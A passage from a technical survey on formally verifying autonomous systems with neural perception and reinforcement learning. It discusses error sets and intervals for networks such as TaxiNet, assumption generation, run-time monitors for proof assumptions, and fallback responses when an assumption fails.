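That one image can decide whether a safety proof succeeds. The taxiing controller responds to "near the centreline, heading left" with a right turn. If the aircraft is already heading right, the turn takes it past its heading limit of 35 degrees. With the set, a model checker finds this run and the proof fails. With the probabilities, the error is unlikely at any one step, but if the aircraft is in this state 100 times, the chance of at least one such error is about 32%. With the intervals, that chance is between 1% and 88%. Ten times as many images with the same error rate would narrow the interval for one step from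 0.01–2.1% to about 0.2–0.7%.

The zero in the table causes the opposite problem. The network never mistook "left" for "right" in 237 images, so the set excludes this error and its estimated probability is zero. A safety proof could then depend on the error never happening just because a small sample didn't include it. Only the interval, which extends to 1.5%, allows for the error. A set built from observed errors may therefore not be an over-approximation of the possible errors.

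### Sets shaped by a safety requirement

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) choose the size of each set differently, by calculating how wrong an estimate can be without causing harm. They then measure how often the real network stays within that limit.

In a simplified example of the calculation, a controller corrects half of a car's estimated distance from the lane's centre at each step, and the true distance must never grow.

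1. Divide the states into cells. One cell might contain all distances from 0.6 to 0.8 metres.
2. Fit a straight line to the training images from that cell. Suppose it shows that the typical estimate is 0.9 times the true distance, so 0.54 metres for a true distance of 0.6.
3. Find the harmful estimate closest to the typical one. Any estimate below zero steers the car away from the centre. At 0.6 metres, the typical estimate is 0.54 metres away from being harmful, and at 0.8 metres it is 0.72 metres away.
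4. Use the smallest of these margins for the whole cell. The set then contains every estimate within 0.54 metres of the typical one.

In the actual study, the estimates include both distance and heading, and an optimisation program finds the smallest margin. A combined measure of the two errors must never grow from one step to the next. The researchers then replaced the camera with the sets and used CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, to verify the controller's code.

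The researchers tested the method on a simulated electric vehicle that uses the LaneNet network to find its lane. The images covered roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. The researchers divided the states into 40, 80 or 160 cells and collected at least 300 training images for each cell. With 160 cells, more than 90% of the test estimates in several cells fell inside the cell's set. Smaller cells helped because each set has to suit the worst state in its cell. The share also rose when the test images showed only two-lane roads. The sets can in principle differ between lighting conditions, but the study's sets combine day and dawn.

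Near the centre of the lane, few estimates fell inside the sets. When the simplified car is exactly centred, any estimate other than zero moves it off the centre, so there is no margin for error. A second experiment, with a robot that drives between rows of corn or tobacco, had the same result. Hsieh and colleagues consider this less of a problem because a centred car is in little danger. However, a car that steers well spends most of its time near the centre, so the proof is weakest in the most common situation. A looser requirement would help. For example, if the simplified car were allowed to drift up to 0.2 metres from the centre, it could tolerate an estimate that is wrong by 0.4 metres when exactly centred.

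The share of estimates inside a set is not a probability of safety, because one estimate outside the set may not take the car out of its lane, and the test images were spread evenly over each cell, unlike the situations on a real drive. An unusual error like the misread heading would lower this share slightly but barely change the set. The safety proof would still hold for the set, but the real network's estimates would sometimes fall outside it.

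### The weakest condition on the network

Fitting the sets to a fixed shape can exclude harmless estimates. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* avoids this by assuming the network can output any estimate and calculating, without using images, exactly which estimates lead to a violation.

In the taxiing model, the aircraft can be on the left, in the centre or on the right of the taxiway, and it can be heading left, straight or right. The network therefore has nine possible estimates. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and 35 degrees of its direction. With perfect estimates, the model checker found no violation, so any violation in the free model comes from a wrong estimate. The calculation then has three main steps:

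1. Let the network return any of the nine estimates at every step, and find all runs that violate a limit.
2. Trace each violation back to the last estimate before it. The controller's command and the aircraft's movement follow automatically from this estimate, so the network had no later chance to prevent the violation.
3. Forbid that estimate in that situation and permit everything else.

The result is the weakest assumption, which a network satisfies if and only if it keeps the modelled aircraft safe. The table gives the permitted estimates for four states. The states on the left are mirror images of those on the right.

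| True state | Commands that violate a limit | Permitted estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, heading straight | None | All 9 |
| Centre, heading right | Right turn | 6 of 9 |
| Right side, heading straight | Right turn | 6 of 9 |
| Right side, heading right | Right turn or straight on | 3 of 9 |

Many wrong estimates are harmless. For example, an aircraft on the right side that is heading right has to turn left, and the controller also turns left if the network returns "centre, heading right". The study's appendix gives error rates measured on 11,108 images. If errors in position and heading are independent, as the study's probabilistic model assumes, these rates imply that the network estimates both correctly in this state 31% of the time and returns a permitted estimate 74% of the time. The other 26% of estimates would take the aircraft over a limit at the next step, so this version of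 TaxiNet doesn't satisfy the condition.

The calculation remains practical when the taxiway is divided more finely. With three position bands, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states and the generated condition has 7. With 101 bands, the model has 92,709 states, the condition has 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds. These figures are for a stricter condition that refers only to the network's estimates, so that it can also serve as a monitor during operation.

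The condition applies in any light and to any network, because it doesn't depend on a sample of images. But it is only a requirement, and nobody can prove that a network as large as TaxiNet meets it on every possible image. The project's industry partner uses the conditions to help write requirements for the network, and a developer could use them in training and testing. The conditions are only as accurate as the model of the aircraft, in which "centre" means anywhere within 2.7 metres of the centreline.

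### Probabilities for each lighting condition

Watson and colleagues use confusion matrices to calculate how often a network's violations of the condition will cause the aircraft to leave the taxiway. They build a Markov chain by adding up, for each true state, the probabilities of all estimates that lead to the same next state.

Earlier work used one confusion matrix for all images. Separate matrices for bright and dark images, again for an aircraft near the centreline, give very different error rates:

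| Error | Bright | Dark | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight estimated as left | 4% | 55% | 31% |
| Right estimated as straight | 1% | 64% | 34% |
| Left estimated as straight | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

In the dark, the network returns "left" for most aircraft that are heading straight. This bias also makes it slightly more accurate for aircraft that are heading left.

The researchers then calculated the probability that the aircraft fails within 40 steps, split into two blocks of 20. They assumed a probability of at least 90% that the aircraft starts in the centre and heading straight, and took the worst case for the remaining probability.

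| Lighting | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% |

Using the combined matrix amounts to redrawing the lighting at every step. This overstates the risk tenfold in bright light and understates it by almost half in the dark.

Lighting can also change in an unpredictable order. Watson and colleagues therefore combine probabilities for the network's errors with a nondeterministic choice of lighting for each block. They look for a condition on the probability distribution over the aircraft's states that has two consequences when it holds at the start of a block. The aircraft fails during that block with probability at most ε in either lighting, and the condition holds again at the end of the block for aircraft that have not failed. The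 probability of failure within k blocks is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, whatever the order of light and dark.

For TaxiNet they proved this with ε = 0.306, which gives a limit of 52% for two blocks and 84% for five. With bright light only, ε is 0.01 and the limit for five blocks is 4.9%. The rule allows the lighting to change only between blocks, so it doesn't cover a shadow that falls across the taxiway for two steps.

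The same method works for conditions other than light. In a second study, a simulated racing car uses Lidar, and the conditions are left turns, right turns and straight sections. The highest probability of failure was 33.8% for four left turns, 6.9% for four right turns and zero for four straight sections. For any order of the three, the researchers could prove only an upper bound of 74% per section, which is too high to be useful. Without left turns, the bound fell to 13%.

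These calculations treat the measured error rates as exact. That would be reasonable for the co-pilot's exploration, but TaxiNet's error rates come from a sample. According to Mitra and colleagues, a 2023 taxiing study had already added confidence intervals to its estimates for this reason.

### Intervals that allow for limited data

An ordinary confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty from limited data, but not for an error rate that varies within a state of the model. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems for a network that detects obstacles in front of a car.

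In one experiment, a simulated detector notices an obstacle with a probability of 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. Suppose an engineer treats this range as one band and collects 1,000 images from it, and the detector notices the obstacle in half of them. The 95% interval for the detection probability is then 47% to 53%, which contains the average over the band but not the probability at either end.

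Cleaveland and colleagues correct this by fitting a smooth curve to all the data and finding how much it changes within each band. Here it changes by almost 25 percentage points, so they widen the interval by that amount on both sides, to between 22% and 78%. A band from 34 to 36 metres might contain only 200 of the images, so its first interval would be wider, at 43% to 57%. But the curve would change by only 5 points, making the final interval 38% to 62%. Narrower bands therefore tighten the final interval until they contain too few images.

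The confidence must also apply to all the intervals at once. To be 95% confident in a model with n intervals, the engineer divides the permitted 5% chance of error by n. For the nine entries in the heading table, each interval needs a confidence of 99.4%, which raises the upper limit for the error seen once from 2.1% to 3.0%.

PRISM then uses the worst-case probability within each interval. Cleaveland and colleagues proved that, at the chosen confidence level, the real system is at least as safe as the lowest probability that PRISM calculates. Every interval must either start above zero or be exactly zero. For an error that never occurred in the data, the engineer should choose a tiny positive lower bound, because an interval of exactly zero would rule the error out again.

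The proof assumes that the detection rate varies within a band by no more than the fitted curve suggests. The researchers say this largely held in their experiments and leave a theoretical analysis for later. A sudden drop in the detection rate, such as from a reflection that blinds the camera at one distance, could violate the assumption.

For a realistic test, they used the driving simulator CARLA and the object detector YOLO11. They recorded 181,000 detection results during 500 slow approaches to a stationary car. In 500 further runs, the moving car started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second and braked when it detected the obstacle, but crashed in 330. The calculated range for the probability of safety contained the measured result for every band width they tried. Without the widening step, the range contained it only for narrow bands, and a model that used the measured detection rates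 without intervals never did. However, the calculated ranges were wide, especially for wide bands.

The images come from only 500 approaches, and results from the same approach are not independent, so the large number of images may give a false impression of precision. A five-metre band would contain about 4,300 results. A detection rate near 50% would be accurate to within about 1.5 points if those results were independent, but only to within about 4.5 points if all the results from each approach were the same within the band. The widening may have covered this difference in the experiment, but the stated confidence doesn't account for it.

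### Learned limits on other people's behaviour

People and other vehicles have no datasheet either. Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, learn limits on their behaviour from a combination of recordings and counterexamples:

1. Collect recordings of how the environment behaves in different situations.
2. Use a search program to look for behaviour that makes the system violate its requirement. At first, only physical limits restrict the search.
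3. Take important moments from the counterexamples and label them as unwanted.
4. Fit limits that permit all the recorded behaviour and exclude as much of the unwanted behaviour as possible.
5. Repeat the search within the new limits until it finds no counterexample.

In one experiment, an autonomous car changes lanes in front of a human-driven car. If only physical limits constrain the human driver, the driver can always accelerate and block the manoeuvre. The researchers used recordings from a database of more than 50 million miles of ordinary driving to learn a maximum acceleration for the human's car that depends on the positions and speeds of both cars. After four rounds, the search found no more counterexamples. When they removed the collision-avoidance rule from the autonomous car's controller, the search found a collision, so the learned limits had not hidden this defect.

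The method's statistical guarantee covers new behaviour from the same source as the recordings. In its simplest version, with eight features and 2,000 independent samples, there is about a 1% chance that the limits exclude more than 1% of real behaviour. However, moments from the same drive are not independent. The counterexamples in later rounds also depend on limits learned from the same recordings, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to the final limits unless the engineer fits them to fresh samples. The search for counterexamples is random, so finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

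A more serious weakness is that the method excludes behaviour for being dangerous. If nobody in the recordings accelerates hard to block a lane change, the fourth step tries to remove drivers who do so from the model, because they would cause a failure. The co-pilot's input template had the same fault when it left out brief GPS errors. A behaviour's absence from the recordings is evidence that it is rare, but it could still happen.

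### Conditions that the data leave out

Mitra and colleagues warn that guarantees built from recorded data are valid only while the system stays within a narrow range of operating conditions. In the taxiing counts, the 95% interval for mistaking "right" for "straight" is 0.2% to 3.3% when computed from the bright images alone, but the measured rate in the dark is 64%. More bright images would have narrowed the interval without making it valid in the dark.

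Hsieh and colleagues respond by limiting their claims. They report where the network often leaves its safe sets and suggest using this to decide where the vehicle may operate. According to Mitra and colleagues, later researchers automated this idea by starting with a wide range of conditions and shrinking it until the abstraction both fits the data and keeps the system safe. For automated landing, this produced safe ranges of ambient light and sun angle. The method works only for conditions that the researchers chose to vary.

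Watson and colleagues' method can cover any sequence of known conditions, but an expert has to list the conditions and supply images for each. Fog and a wet taxiway, for example, would each need a confusion matrix. Cleaveland and colleagues' intervals account for chance variation within a sample, but not for a different kind of scene. Their CARLA tests used a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle, and the theorem doesn't extend the result to a different obstacle, such as a grey lorry.

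Assumption generation best addresses the objection, because its condition on the network is the same in fog as in sunshine. A team can test a new network, or an old one in new weather, without repeating the proof about the rest of the system, although testing in new weather still requires images from that weather.

For future work, Mitra and colleagues suggest combining many simulated images with a few real ones and adding a detector that recognises unfamiliar images during operation. Even the 3% risk for bright taxiing depends on knowing that the light is still bright. The aircraft could carry a light sensor and stop when it gets dark, but the proof would need an error bound for that sensor too.

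## Checking the assumptions during operation

A proof covers only the input sequences that the input generator can produce. If a sensor's error grows faster in flight than the model allows, the aircraft may still be safe, but the proof no longer shows it. A run-time monitor is a program that checks the system's inputs and outputs against the proof's assumptions during operation and raises an alarm when they violate one.

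The monitor and the proof should use the same assumptions. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) uses one description of the environment twice, first to verify the agent and then to check the real environment. For the co-pilot, an engineer could use Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *NuRV*, a monitoring tool that includes all of nuXmv's functions and accepts nuXmv models as assumptions. If no run of the model matches the observed inputs, the monitor reports that the system is "out of model".

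Such monitors can be large. *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (2024) reports that NuRV's smallest monitor file was 26 MB, while the largest from the study's own tool, BehaVerify, was 582 KB. But a NuRV monitor can sometimes detect a violation well in advance, because it includes a model of what the system can do next.

### From assumptions to checks

Many assumptions in the illustrative generator relate one step to the next, so a monitor can test them on each pair of consecutive readings. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a compiler that turns such assumptions into a monitor. At each step, the monitor evaluates every assumption on the current inputs, the robot's outputs and the next inputs, and lists the ones that failed.

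The co-pilot's main assumptions could lead to these checks:

| Assumption | Run-time check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| At most one sensor is faulty, and working sensors are off by at most 2 | At least one pair of sensors differs by no more than 4 | Two sensors that drift together |
| The inertial unit's error changes by at most 2 per step | Successive measurements are compatible with this limit | A drift that stays within the limit |
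| A misreading lasts less than ten seconds | A timer runs while a sensor disagrees with the others | A wrong reading that looks normal |
| The pilot answers within five seconds | A timer starts when the warning appears | Whether the pilot understood the warning |
| At most two wrong rewards occur in a row, after at least eight correct ones | Counters track rewards that conflict with the earlier ones | Which rewards are wrong |

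The last check needs a substitute for the pilot's true preference. In the learning model, the first eight rewards are always correct, so the monitor can treat the first reward as that preference. It raises an alarm if any of the first eight rewards conflicts with the first, if three conflicting rewards arrive in a row, or if a new conflict begins before eight more rewards have agreed. An alarm means either that sensor error has corrupted too many rewards or that the pilot has changed their mind. The monitor can't detect the case where every reward is wrong, because the rewards then all agree.

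Fairness assumptions need a deadline before they can be checked during operation. A monitor can never detect a violation of the assumption that the pilot eventually answers, because the answer might still come. If each answer is due within five seconds, the monitor can detect a late one. Every run that meets this deadline also satisfies the original assumption, so the existing proof still applies.

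Where the monitor reads its data also matters, because a software library between a program and its environment can change the form of the inputs. For this reason, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, add a second proof that the monitor's alarms correspond to real violations of the assumptions. The co-pilot needs a similar argument for the program that calculates the differences between sensors.

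### Errors that nobody can measure directly

The true sensor error is usually unavailable, since a system with access to it could correct the reading. A monitor can still compute which true errors are possible. For example, it can do so when the inertial unit's true error lies between 0 and 12 and changes by at most 2 per step, and each measurement is within 2 of the true error.

1. The first measurement is 3, so the true error is between 1 and 5.
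2. One step later, the true error must be between 0 and 7.
3. If the second measurement is 9, the true error must also be between 7 and 11. Only 7 satisfies both conditions.
4. If the second measurement is 10 instead, the true error must be at least 8. No value is possible, so at least one assumption is false.

A simpler monitor that applied the limit of 2 directly to the measurements would raise a false alarm at the jump from 3 to 9. The interval method avoids this false alarm, but it can't detect a violation that measurement error could explain.

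*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) develops this kind of reasoning for imprecise and missing inputs. Its monitor needs only constant memory and loses no information for some types of data, including Boolean values and linear arithmetic. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta) uses a model of the system to reason about its unobservable parts. In the illustrative generator, the variable `faulty` is one such part.

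Uncertainty about time has the same effect. If the clock readings for a warning and its answer could be off by a combined 0.3 seconds, an answer measured at 5.2 seconds may have met the five-second deadline. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) presents an algorithm for monitors that must allow for errors in both data and timing.

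A monitor can also estimate the probability that an assumption holds. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) build a separate monitor for each assumption, such as that the system started in a safe region or that measurement noise stays within its limit. They adjust each monitor's output to match how often the assumption held in test data, then combine the adjusted outputs, most simply by multiplying them. For example, confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

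Two studies tested the combined monitor, one on a car that has to climb a hill and the other on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. For the car, the average gap between the combined confidence and the actual frequency of success was 0.13, compared with 0.24 and 0.29 for the separate monitors. For the underwater vehicle it was 0.107, only slightly better than the 0.111 of the better single monitor. In the worst confidence band, the combined monitor overstated the chance of success by about 18 percentage points in both studies. A confidence of 0.95 from such a monitor is therefore useful as a warning signal but can't replace a proof.

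### Justified Speculative Control

A monitor can also restrict what a learning agent does. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer present Justified Speculative Control (JSC), which begins with a proof of a formula of this form:

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

The program `ctrl` chooses an action, and `plant` describes how the physical world responds. The formula means that if the system starts in a state described by `init`, it is in a safe state after any number of such rounds. The controller is nondeterministic and may permit several actions in the same state. The proof covers all of them, and the learner can find out which works best.

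A theorem prover, KeYmaera X, derives two monitors from the formula. The controller monitor tests whether the verified controller permits an action in the current state. The model monitor tests whether the latest observed change fits the model. Each round has four steps:

1. Compare the previous state, the last action and the current state with the model.
2. If they match, let the learner choose among the permitted actions. If they don't, let it choose any action at all.
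3. Carry out the action and observe the new state.
4. Update the learned values.

The theorem states that every state reached during learning is safe, whichever learning algorithm the agent uses. It requires a valid safety proof, a start in `init`, and an accurate model, meaning that `plant` allows the real response to every permitted action. The agent must also observe the entire state. If the controller permits no action in some state, the formal learning process stops there. For the algorithm, the authors therefore assume that at least one permitted action always exists.

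The second step explains the word "speculative". If the model is wrong, its list of safe actions may be wrong too, and an action outside the list might be the only way to avoid an accident. But the theorem no longer guarantees safety once the model has failed, and the monitor detects a mismatch only after it has happened.

Fulton and Platzer tested JSC in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car must follow another without hitting it or losing it. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning, first with an accurate model and then with a disturbance that moved the cars 2 units closer in 5% of steps. These are the results from 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps:

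| Environment | Method | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | JSC | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model | Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With disturbance | JSC | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With disturbance | Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The absence of crashes in the accurate environment agrees with the theorem. The evidence that JSC improves learning is much weaker. JSC followed steadily from more starting states than Q-learning, but it still fell behind from 96% of starting states. According to the paper's text, JSC fell behind less often than Q-learning, but the paper's table shows the opposite. Q-learning was also a poor baseline, because its number of crashes hardly changed after 1,000 training steps.

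In a modified version, the learner received a reward for returning to states that fit the model. This reduced crashes from 41 to 34 when disturbances occurred in half of all steps. When they occurred in 5% of steps, crashes fell from 3 to 2, which could easily be chance.

### When the monitor reads a faulty sensor

Neither JSC experiment included sensor error. The disturbance moved the cars themselves, and the agent still observed their positions correctly. A faulty distance sensor would affect the two monitors differently.

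Suppose the sensor always reports 3 metres too much. The error cancels out when the model monitor compares one distance with the next, so the observed motion fits the model. But the controller monitor uses the measured distance, and may permit an acceleration that is safe at 10 metres but not at the true distance of 7. An error that drifts slowly is almost as hard to detect. For the proof to hold again, the engineer has to subtract the largest possible sensor error from the measured distance before checking an action.

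A sudden wrong reading has the opposite effect. The cars may be moving as the model predicts, but the observed jump doesn't fit the model, so JSC lets the learner choose any action. Most safety systems instead become more cautious after a false alarm. If the co-pilot worked like JSC, a brief GPS error could suspend the rule that requires a warning in the Safety range. An agent with unreliable sensors should therefore respond to a mismatch with a cautious fallback unless other evidence shows that the model is wrong.

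Exact equations would also cause constant alarms. In the model, a car that starts at 10 metres per second and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared travels exactly 5.25 metres in half a second, but any real sensor would give a slightly different figure. The monitor therefore needs a tolerance, and the verified model has to allow the same tolerance, or the proof won't cover the readings that the monitor accepts.

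### A monitor for the taxiing network

The aircraft's true position and heading are not available while it taxis, so the monitor uses a condition that refers only to the TaxiNet network's estimates. This is the stricter condition from *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*.

This works because the modelled aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight, and each estimate determines the controller's command. The monitor can therefore compute where the aircraft must be by following the commands from that starting point. For example, if an estimate of "centre, heading left" makes the aircraft turn right, the aircraft ends up on the right side, heading right. The monitor then aborts the taxiing unless the next estimate causes a left turn. Each of the monitor's seven states corresponds to one safe state that the aircraft can reach.

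PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft with this monitor never leaves the taxiway or exceeds its heading limit. This guarantee depends on the model of the aircraft, but not on the network's accuracy. If a gust pushes the real aircraft sideways, the monitor continues from the wrong position, and the estimates may not reveal the error.

The monitor also stops the aircraft often. Based on the error rates in the study's appendix, the chance of an abort is 8% within two estimates and 49% within ten. The study found that this probability approaches 1 as taxiing gets longer, although it rises much more slowly with a more accurate version of the network. The monitor would therefore be impractical with the less accurate network unless the aircraft could recover without aborting.

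### Monitors of the learning process

An agent can stay within its safety limits and still learn badly. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, propose three monitors of the learning process:

- The first estimates how uncertain the learned values are because of limited experience.
- The second estimates how close the agent's current behaviour is to the best possible.
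- The third predicts how many interactions the agent needs to evaluate a new way of behaving, or an old one after the rewards have changed.

The third is the easiest to connect to the learning rate α. If the agent updates all its values in each round, the expected change from one round to the next shrinks by a factor of 1 − α(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. With fixed rewards, the number of rounds needed to bring an initial change D below a limit ε is:

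log(D/ε) / log(1/(1 − α(1 − γ)))

In the researchers' fictional example, a police department assigns a patrol car to one of three areas in each of six shifts per night. The rewards range from 0 to 3, α is 0.75 and γ is 0.5, so D is at most 6. With ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 10.2 rounds, or about 61 shifts if each situation comes up once every six shifts. Their monitor estimated 62 shifts, and in a simulation the values settled after about 30.

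For the simplified co-pilot learner with α = 0.25 and γ = 0, D is at most 2, and reaching the same limit takes 13 rewards. If only 2% of all rewards concern Level 2 GPS errors, the agent needs about 650 rewards before that value settles. This estimate assumes that the rewards don't conflict. If wrong rewards arrive at irregular intervals, the value may never settle.

The first monitor compares the bias and spread of the estimated values with limits (5% and 2% in the example). It gives no result until the agent has tried every action in every state. A co-pilot that never stays silent about Level 2 Lidar errors would therefore remain "unverified", so the engineer would at least know about the gap.

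However, the monitor measures the amount of experience, not its quality. If a misaligned Lidar map makes every reward for one error range wrong, the rewards are still consistent and the monitor reports that the agent has learned well. The check on conflicting rewards wouldn't detect the problem either. The method also requires a finite number of states, so it doesn't yet apply to most agents based on neural networks.

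### Several models at once

An engineer who isn't sure which model is right can keep several. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) extends JSC in this way. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model and discards a model when an observation contradicts it. It can also choose safe actions that help distinguish the models, such as braking gently to find out how well the brakes work.

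The theorem guarantees safety if one of the original models is accurate and some action is always safe under all the remaining ones. In another cruise control simulation, an unknown factor changed the effect of the car's acceleration. The new method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while JSC had 204.

Sensor error could undermine this guarantee, because one bad reading can contradict the accurate model and cause the algorithm to discard it permanently. To prevent this, each model has to include the possible sensor error, and Fulton and Platzer provide a way to add a disturbance to a model and adjust its proof. If readings contradict every model, the published algorithm also lets the agent do anything, because every action is trivially "safe under all remaining models" when none remain. An engineer should add a rule that switches to a fallback in this case.

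*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes applying a similar test to learning. The agent would keep a set of world models that fit its data, and change its behaviour only after certifying that the change is an improvement under all of them. Suppose a warehouse robot discovers a shortcut that its main model predicts is safe. If the robot has rarely used the shortcut, another plausible model may include forklift traffic there, in which case the verifier would reject the change.

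A safety version of this test would suit the co-pilot. Suppose the agent must warn about every true error of 12, and the engineer doesn't know whether measurements are off by at most 1 or at most 2. Raising the warning threshold from 10 to 11 is safe under the first model but not the second, so the agent would have to reject a learned change that did this. It could accept the change later if tests against a more accurate position source ruled out the second model.

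Delgrange's paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. According to Delgrange, existing methods for certifying updates under several models work when the data are already collected and the states fit in a table, but they need a lot of data and don't scale to general problems. Recent theorems extend the idea to neural networks but don't yet provide a practical algorithm that uses the world model to choose actions. Fulton and Platzer's method has worked in simulation, but it restricts actions and doesn't certify updates.

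### Responses to a violated assumption

The right response depends on which assumption has failed:

| Response | Most suitable situation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop learning | The rewards conflict more than the proof allows | The agent keeps any mistakes it has already learned |
| Return to fixed rules | The learned values are doubtful but the sensors are within their limits | The rules may depend on the same sensors |
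| Hand over to a person | The agent can't tell which sensor is right | The person may be busy or slow to respond |
| Verify again | Engineers know the new limits and have time | The proof may take longer than the emergency |

Stopping the learning is simple, but the monitor should check each reward before the agent learns from it. With α = 0.25, a third wrong reward in a row can make the agent stop warning. Freezing the value after the second wrong reward preserves the warnings, but it also preserves an outdated preference if the pilot really has changed their mind.

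The co-pilot's fixed rules cover only the Normal and Safety ranges, so a fallback needs a rule for the two levels in between. Warning at both levels is the cautious choice, but it doesn't help if the measurement error exceeds its limit. If a true error of 12 can appear as 5, the fallback would classify it as Normal and give no warning.

In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch suggests acting before an assumption fails. A monitor would calculate how close each decision comes to being unsafe and compare these margins with those seen in training. Unusually small margins could indicate unfamiliar conditions early enough for a verified fallback to work. The monitor is part of a proposed framework, and Mitsch lists detecting such differences as an open challenge.

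Handing over to a person works only if that person is paying attention. If the pilot is assumed to answer within five seconds but doesn't, sending another message is a poor response, as the counterexample with the silent pilot suggests. The co-pilot should instead choose a sensor by a fixed rule. When a different assumption fails, the pilot needs to know which one, because "the three sensors all disagree" calls for a different action from "the warning preferences may be wrong".

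Repeating the verification in flight would usually take too long, but engineers can verify several versions in advance. For example, a learning rate of 0.18 keeps the agent's preference through three wrong rewards in a row if at least twelve correct ones come first. After an alarm about three conflicting rewards, the co-pilot could switch to this rate. The calculation holds for any starting value between −1 and 1, so it applies from the moment of the switch. However, the preference is secure only after the next twelve correct rewards.

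An engineer should also verify the monitor and its fallback as part of the system. The model must include the violation of the assumption, the delay before the alarm and every state in which the fallback may have to take over. BehaVerify's developers removed each monitor from their drone model to test whether it was needed. nuXmv found that the drone could crash without the safety monitor and could fly back and forth between two points forever without the progress monitor.
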